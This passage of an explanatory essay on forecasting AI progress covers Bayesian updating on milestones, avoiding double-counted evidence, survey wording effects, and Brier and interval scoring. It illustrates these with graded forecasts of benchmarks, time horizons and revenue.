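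The last row uses the strict date chosen earlier. heise's *GPT-5.4* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% when it came out in February 2026, just above the human score of 72.4%. OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 the following month. Counting either result would shorten the wait to about 16 months.

Aschenbrenner's forecast held up well against the first product, which arrived four months later. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost the same and ran at the same speed as its predecessor, so Anthropic probably didn't need a much larger model. Anthropic reported that Claude generalized surprisingly quickly after training on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and that it retried tasks when it ran into obstacles.

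Computer use improved gradually rather than "in one fell swoop." Claude scored far below people at launch, and it took several newer models to match them. Later models also had unused ability. A better scaffold more than doubled o3's score, but the score was still well below the human baseline.

In the months before the first product, developers also had to do more than join finished parts. The software developer Simon Willison points out that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't give the coordinates of a point on a screenshot, so they couldn't reliably indicate where to click. Google's Gemini could already return boxes around objects. For Claude, though, listing only "tool use" and "image input" as the parts would start the count of months too early. Anthropic's researchers needed a lot of trial and error before the quick progress began.

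Going from first product to human baseline in eighteen months is very fast compared with self-driving cars, and the kind of reasoning Erdil recommends suggests why. A program can check a saved spreadsheet in a moment, and an agent can ruin thousands of virtual machines in training without hurting anyone. Developers can't let cars learn from real crashes this way. How quickly the next combination comes may therefore depend on how easy it is to practice and check.

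Models that passed OSWorld-Verified still lacked important abilities, as the Olympic analogy would suggest. The best model at first finished only about a fifth of the much longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, mostly because of the lapses in attention and judgment described earlier. The top partial score then rose from 54.8% to 77.9% in about three months. So the earlier milestone was a poor guide to whether models had these abilities, but the abilities improved quickly.

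This is only one case, and it is in this comparison because it succeeded. Combinations that still fail have no end date to put in the table. On the robot tasks that need both memory and physical skill, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 12% of the time in 2026, and nobody knows how long the rest will take. To estimate a typical wait, forecasters would need a list of combinations written in advance. Aschenbrenner's five obstacles come close to such a list. Models now often reason before they answer, and METR estimates that they can complete tasks that take people a working week. But the list has no thresholds, so people could argue indefinitely about whether models have long-term memory.

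### Where simple scaffolding gains remain

If current models have unused ability, we should be able to say where. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* did this for software engineering (SWE) in spring 2026. It found the largest gains on huge programming tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. It tentatively estimated that publicly available models have a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks. That is around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, whereas Redwood Research had expected about 4 times.

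An agent can write tests for such a task and keep revising its program until they pass. It still makes bad decisions, but the tests reveal many of them and it can try again. On each of two large software projects, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work after a person spent one or two hours writing guidance. On a research task that involved improving something already well optimized, they made a few days' to a little over a week's progress. They weren't good at finding ideas or deciding which ones to pursue.

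Redwood Research expects scaffolding to matter most when a task would fill at least a third of the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. It doesn't think poor scaffolding explains most of the gap on METR's tasks, where models run into real limits. Taste and judgment are also improving more slowly than general skill as an agent, and a scaffold can only partly compensate for weaknesses in them, for example by having the agent work more thoroughly.

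These results don't transfer directly to operating a computer, because Redwood Research's category excludes tasks that need vision or mouse clicks. But they suggest looking at which errors an agent can detect by checking its work. An agent entering receipts could compare its total with the bank statement to catch a rent of 1,540 that should be 1,450, but this wouldn't catch a correct amount in the wrong row. No such check can reveal that an agent filing an expense claim should have asked the user a question.

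Unused ability matters for safety tests too. Davidson and colleagues argue that testers should treat a measured dangerous ability as a lower limit, since someone may cheaply improve the model after its release. They recommend a safety buffer, with protective measures triggered before the model reaches a dangerous level. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time.

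### Updating a forecast on a new milestone

Bayes' rule shows how much a new milestone should change a forecast. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.

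Suppose that in January 2023 a forecaster gave a 20% chance that, by the end of 2030, a publicly available agent could keep a small firm's books for a year without supervision. The forecaster also gave an 85% chance that AI would match newcomers at operating a computer by the end of 2026 if the bookkeeping milestone was going to be reached, and a 50% chance if it wasn't. These numbers are invented, but any forecaster who updates on the news needs estimates of this kind.

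The starting odds are $0.20/0.80 = 0.25$, and the likelihood ratio is $0.85/0.50 = 1.7$. Once the forecaster sees that AI has reached the computer milestone, the odds should rise to $0.25 \times 1.7 = 0.425$, a probability of about 30%. The increase from 20% is modest because the milestone was fairly likely either way.

The same rule can show how strongly someone has reacted to evidence. Redwood Research raised its probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 for all the evidence behind the change, including several better models than expected and the results on large programming tasks.

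### Counting the same evidence three times

The bookkeeping forecaster might also want to update on tool use and multimodal perception, since AI reached milestones in those as well. Treating all three as independent evidence gives:

| Ability reached by the end of 2026 | Chance if the bookkeeping milestone will be reached | Chance if it won't | Likelihood ratio | Forecast so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
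| Tool use | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Multimodal perception | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 36% |
| Computer operation | 85% | 50% | 1.7 | 49% |

The forecast should be 30%, not 49%. An agent can operate a computer through its screen only if it can call tools and understand images, so the chance of seeing all three abilities is the same as the chance of seeing computer operation. The combined likelihood ratio is therefore 1.7, which gives a forecast of 30%. The extra 19 points come from counting the component abilities again.

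Real milestones rarely overlap this completely. A test of tool use can require skills that computer operation doesn't, and then it adds some evidence of its own. But models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so even milestones that don't depend on each other often arrive together for the same reason.

If the news arrives one piece at a time, each new likelihood has to take account of what the forecaster already knows. Say the chance of AI having both component abilities was 88% if the bookkeeping milestone will be reached and 55% if it won't. Seeing them raises the forecast from 20% to 29%. What computer operation then adds depends on how hard it is to join the parts:

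| View of joining the parts | Chance of computer operation, given the parts, if the bookkeeping milestone will be reached | The same, if it won't | Forecast after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly automatic | 97% | 91% | 30% |
| Difficult | 80% | 40% | 44% |

A new combination should therefore hardly change the views of someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that combinations follow quickly, because they already expected it. It should do more to change the views of someone who thinks joining the parts is the hard step.

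Arguments can overlap in the same way as milestones. Aschenbrenner supports the case for unhobbling with a survey that found gains of 5 to 30 times on many benchmarks, which appears to be the review by Davidson and colleagues. If so, a reader who finds both works persuasive has seen that evidence only once. A forecast can also include a development before it happens. Redwood Research assumed that AI would speed up AI research as it improved, and warns against counting that speedup again when it appears.

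A simple limit helps catch such mistakes. Because $P(E \mid H)$ can't be more than 1,

$$P(H \mid E) \le \frac{P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

If a forecaster gives the bookkeeping milestone a 29% chance and is already 93% sure that computer operation will arrive, the arrival of computer operation can't justify raising the bookkeeping forecast above about 31%. A forecaster who raises it to 49% must have been less sure about computer operation than they said, or must be counting some evidence twice.

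## Asking forecasters and scoring their answers

The forecaster in the bookkeeping example started from an invented 20%. Real starting figures usually come from asking people, whose answers depend on who they are and how the question is worded. After the deadline, a scoring rule gives each answer a numerical score. Enough forecasts about AI have now come due to show where people tend to go wrong.

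### Whom to ask

AI researchers know the technology, but most have little practice in forecasting. Superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, tend to know less about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. They were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known outcomes, which also covered subjects like climate technology and nuclear weapons. On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

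Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. But neither individual forecasters nor the median beat a formula that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow changes or unlikely events, which favor simple formulas, so this result may not fully apply to AI.

A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. In the institute's regular survey of AI experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), about half of the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. With that split, if the typical expert's uncertainty about a date has a standard deviation of 5 years, the standard deviation for the whole group is about $5\sqrt{2} \approx 7$ years. Anyone who adopts a single expert's range will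 therefore be overconfident.

### Asking for a date or for a probability

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the wording of two common questions about a milestone. In one, forecasters estimate how likely it is that the milestone will be "achieved and made public" in 1, 5 and 10 years. In the other, they estimate how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve of probability over time, so they should agree. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers they didn't, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found no clear guidance on which was more accurate.

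The 2023 survey found the same effect. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers and assigned each person one of the two versions at random. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. One question was about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead) put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally and got a combined date of 2047.

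Asking about occupations instead of tasks produced an even larger gap. The 50% date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116, although an occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks. The researchers don't know why the answers differed, but people asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon, and may also have imagined more physical work.

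When a milestone has a deadline, it is usually better to ask forecasters for a probability than a date, because a probability can be scored at the deadline, while an answer like "2045" can't be fully scored until the milestone arrives. But a probability for a single distant deadline reveals little about timing. The median expert in the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of them, came in September 2026. The 60% forecast scores fairly well, but it doesn't show whether anyone expected this so soon. In the 2023 survey, the 50% point for solving such problems was 27 years away, around 2050, so the size of the error is clear.

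A good survey would ask a random half of the group for probabilities at several deadlines, including near ones, and the other half for dates. If the two sets of answers differ by a factor of two, the report should give both.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$B = (p - o)^2.$$

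Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 20% to an event that happens scores $(0.2 - 1)^2 = 0.64$. If it doesn't happen, the score is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Under this rule, forecasters get their lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is 20%, a forecaster who says 20% will average $0.2 \times 0.64 + 0.8 \times 0.04 = 0.16$, while one who says 0% will average 0.20 and one who says 50% will average 0.25. A single score is weak evidence of skill, though, because even the forecaster who correctly says 20% will score 0.64 one time in five.

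### Scoring a range

For a date or a benchmark score, forecasters often give a range. The interval score charges them for its width and adds a penalty if the outcome falls outside. If the range runs from $l$ to $u$, should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, and leaves equal chances on both sides, then for an outcome $x$,

$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - x,\; x - u,\; 0).$$

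Suppose two people each give a 60% range for the same milestone, so that $\alpha = 0.4$ and each month outside the range costs 5 points:

| Milestone arrives | Range March to September 2027 | Range January 2027 to January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 6 | 24 |
| December 2027 | 6 + 15 = 21 | 24 |
| June 2028 | 6 + 45 = 51 | 24 |

The narrow range still scores better if it misses by three months, but not if it misses by nine. For quantities that keep doubling, such as time horizons or revenue, measuring the range's width and the size of the miss in doublings makes more sense.

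### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a survey by the website AI Digest. The 421 participants came mainly through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were:

| Question | At the start | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
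|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (computer operation) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
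| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Outcome 1.9 times the forecast |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | Forecast 3.2 times the outcome |

The size of the forecast error on OSWorld depends on what counts as a result. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which matches Simular's best-of-ten score from December 2025. Using 66.3% would halve the error.

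On Cybench, many participants didn't extend the existing trend, or thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself, which used an August figure for OpenAI. The true starting point was about $6.4 billion. If participants had applied the same growth to that figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion, still well below the outcome.

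The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time would score. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters. A fourth question, on persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped that category from its ratings.

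### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* included predictions for two of the same benchmarks, with specific dates. Its forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 was about 10 points too high.

Its OSWorld forecasts were much more accurate. It predicted a score of 65% for August 2025, when the best verified score was about 61%. It also predicted that companies would have unreleased models scoring 80% by December and would release one in April 2026. Nobody outside the companies can check the December figure, but Holo3 reached a verified 80.4% on 20 April 2026.

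The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, and found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion about four months late, and AI had sped up research programming much less than predicted.

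The 65% depends on how they averaged the predictions. They gave each category equal weight because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The pace for METR's 80% time horizon is 104% using the trajectory the authors intended, or 66% using the one they originally published, which contained an error.

### The 24-hour forecast

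Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, despite overestimating nearly every benchmark and predicting only about $17 billion in revenue. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. The record was then just under 5 hours.

By early March, Cotra had called this much too conservative in another Planned Obsolescence post. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with ten months left. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours.

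In November, METR estimated that recent models had a horizon of about 40 hours. That is 0.7 doublings above the January forecast and 1.3 doublings below the March guess of 100 hours. METR had changed its tasks and the year isn't over, so neither error is final. At the recent pace, a model released at the end of December would have a horizon of nearly 80 hours. The March guess would then be closer, but still too high.

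The January range of 15 to 40 hours spans 1.4 doublings. An outcome of 40 hours is at the upper edge of the range and incurs no penalty, so the interval score is 1.4. If METR reports 80 hours before the year ends, the outcome will be one doubling above the range and the score will be $1.4 + 5 \times 1 = 6.4$. A range of 10 to 100 hours would have scored 3.3 with either outcome.

Cotra had also listed ten tasks, giving five of them about an 80% chance of being possible by the end of 2026 and the other five about 20%. In August, Planned Obsolescence reported their status:

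| Area | 80% forecast | Status in August | 20% forecast | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Reached | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not reached |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute film | On track | Make a festival-quality film of over 10 minutes | Not reached |
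| Game design | Make a sellable but poor visual novel | Probably reached | Make a long, very good text game | Not reached |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Reached | Write a paper for a top journal | Arguable |

If four of the five likely tasks and one of the five unlikely ones are possible by the end of the year, the average Brier score will be 0.16, which is what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect. Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted.

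The grading is loose because nobody ran an official test of party planning, and Cotra relied heavily on two AI models to assess the evidence. Their assessments of the party differed, and one model's assessment was that an AI had probably organized one somewhere without anybody documenting it. Naming a test and a judge would have avoided this.

### A panel that was nearly overtaken

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Participants forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

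Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year takes 1.2 doublings, or one about every 7 months, which was METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019. METR had already published a shorter doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which would have given a forecast of about 5.8 hours.

### Which way the errors run

People often say that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate real-world use. The records don't support this as a general rule:

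| Forecasts | Benchmarks and similar tests | Real-world measures |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament, from 2019 | Too low | Economic indicators slightly too high, perhaps by chance |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Far too low | No AI results given |
| AI Digest, for 2025 | Two about right, two too low, one too high | Revenue too low, public concern too high |
| Cotra, for 2025 | Mostly too high | Revenue too low, public concern too high |
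| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | SWE-bench too high, OSWorld close | Revenue slightly too low, company value and programming speedup too high |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Almost overtaken within weeks | No results yet |
| Cotra, for 2026 | Too low so far | No final results |

The first row comes from *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), which covers the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto also found that forecasters had overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of publications.

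The older records fit the popular view fairly well, at least on benchmarks. For 2025, benchmark forecasts missed in both directions, while revenue forecasts were too low in all three records that included them. "Real-world use" is too broad a category. In 2025, companies spent far more on AI than forecasters expected, but programmers gained less from it than *AI 2027* had assumed, and the public worried less. A forecaster who corrects for past errors should therefore use the record for the same kind of quantity. Even then, the correction should be small, because these groups overlap and a few fast or slow years affected all of them.

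### Asking AI models

AI models can also make forecasts. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on CUSP, a collection of scientific advances. When a model had to name a month, its score was $e^{-0.1d}$, where $d$ is the error in months. A forecast three months off scores 0.74, and one a year off scores 0.30.

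In one question, the six models were told that the best OSWorld-Verified score in April 2026 was 79.6% and were asked when it would reach 83%. It reached 83% in May, but all six predicted a later month. A logistic trend through 60.8% in July 2025 and 79.6% in April 2026 gives June, and a forecast of June would have scored 0.90.

The models also forecast scores for October 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, they predicted between 59% and 68% without tools, up from 56.8% in April. The study predates October, so it doesn't include the outcomes.

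The models' forecasts were also too late for published advances in general. The median error was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for the much older GPT-4o. But the test makes forecasters look late because it included only advances that had appeared by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so its forecast for any later advance could be only a few months too early but many years too late. A well-calibrated forecaster would also have allowed for advances taking longer, and the test would have counted that as a mistake. The OSWorld question doesn't have this fault, because Wu and colleagues asked it without knowing the answer, but it is a single case.

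Specialized forecasting systems do much better on ordinary questions about the news. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no significant difference between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. A year earlier, the professionals had won clearly. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says it is unclear how well this skill carries over to less traditional questions. For now, an AI forecast of a milestone is an extra opinion that is easy to get, and the system that made it is worth testing on a few recent milestones that weren't in its training data.

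### Combining judgment with a trend

A simple way to combine a panel's forecast with a fitted trend is to average their probabilities. The trend calculated earlier gave a 67% chance that the time horizon would reach a working month by the end of June 2027. Suppose a panel's median is 45%. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 56%, and the Brier scores are:

| Forecast | If AI reaches the milestone | If it doesn't |
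|---|---|---|
| Trend, 67% | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Panel, 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average, 56% | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The average forecast never has the best score, but its score is always at least as good as the mean of the other two scores. This is because the error is squared, and it is one reason combining forecasts tends to help.

The weights given to the trend and to judgment should depend on the data. The trend deserves at least half the weight when there is a long series of comparable measurements, because it was so hard to beat in the 2022 tournament. If there is no series, as with planning a wedding, most of the weight has to go to judgment. When the panel members have all looked at the same chart, their agreement with the trend isn't independent support for it.

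Experts can also estimate the inputs to a trend instead of a final date, which shows how much the forecast depends on their judgment. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that starts from how much AI speeds up programming. One forecaster's central estimate was a factor of 2, after weighing a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2 against a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4. In the model, the excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, so programming would be five times as fast after 10 months if the starting factor is 2, but only after almost 22 months if it is 1.2.

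### When a milestone arrives early

The AI Futures Project adjusts its forecasts by writing down a detailed trajectory, later estimating how fast reality has moved in comparison, and stretching or shrinking the rest of the timeline to match. In *AI 2027*, for example, the events forecast for January 2027 come 21 months after publication. At 65% of the forecast pace, they would take $21/0.65 \approx 32$ months and happen in December 2027.

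The same method works when progress is faster than expected. Suppose a forecaster expected agents to master single receipts in 10 months and a full month of bookkeeping 10 months after that. The receipts milestone arrives after only 7 months, a pace of $10/7 \approx 1.43$. There are three reasonable ways to revise the date of the second milestone:

| Assumption | Further wait | Total from the start |
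|---|---|---|
| The early result was luck, and the pace is unchanged | 10 months | 17 months |
| Part luck, part faster progress (pace of 1.2) | 8.3 months | 15.3 months |
| The faster pace will continue | 7 months | 14 months |

Even the most cautious revision moves the forecast date for the second milestone 3 months earlier, if the first milestone is a necessary step toward it. If developers simply trained on the receipts test, the second date may not need to change.

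Before choosing a row, the forecaster should find out why the milestone came early. If the starting figure was outdated, as in the revenue question, the forecaster should correct it and leave the growth rate unchanged. Several unrelated milestones arriving early would be better evidence of faster overall progress. Even then, Cotra decided not to automatically assign higher probabilities to more extreme milestones, partly because the listed tasks were easy to specify and therefore easier than average for AI.

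Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project moved one forecaster's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons included METR's revised time horizons and results from new models. The project had moved its dates later during 2025. Changing direction like this is normal if each change follows the evidence, but large changes after a single noisy result are risky. Cotra raised a time-horizon forecast from 24 hours to over 100 after an estimate with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A revision half as large, measured in doublings, would have given about 49 hours.
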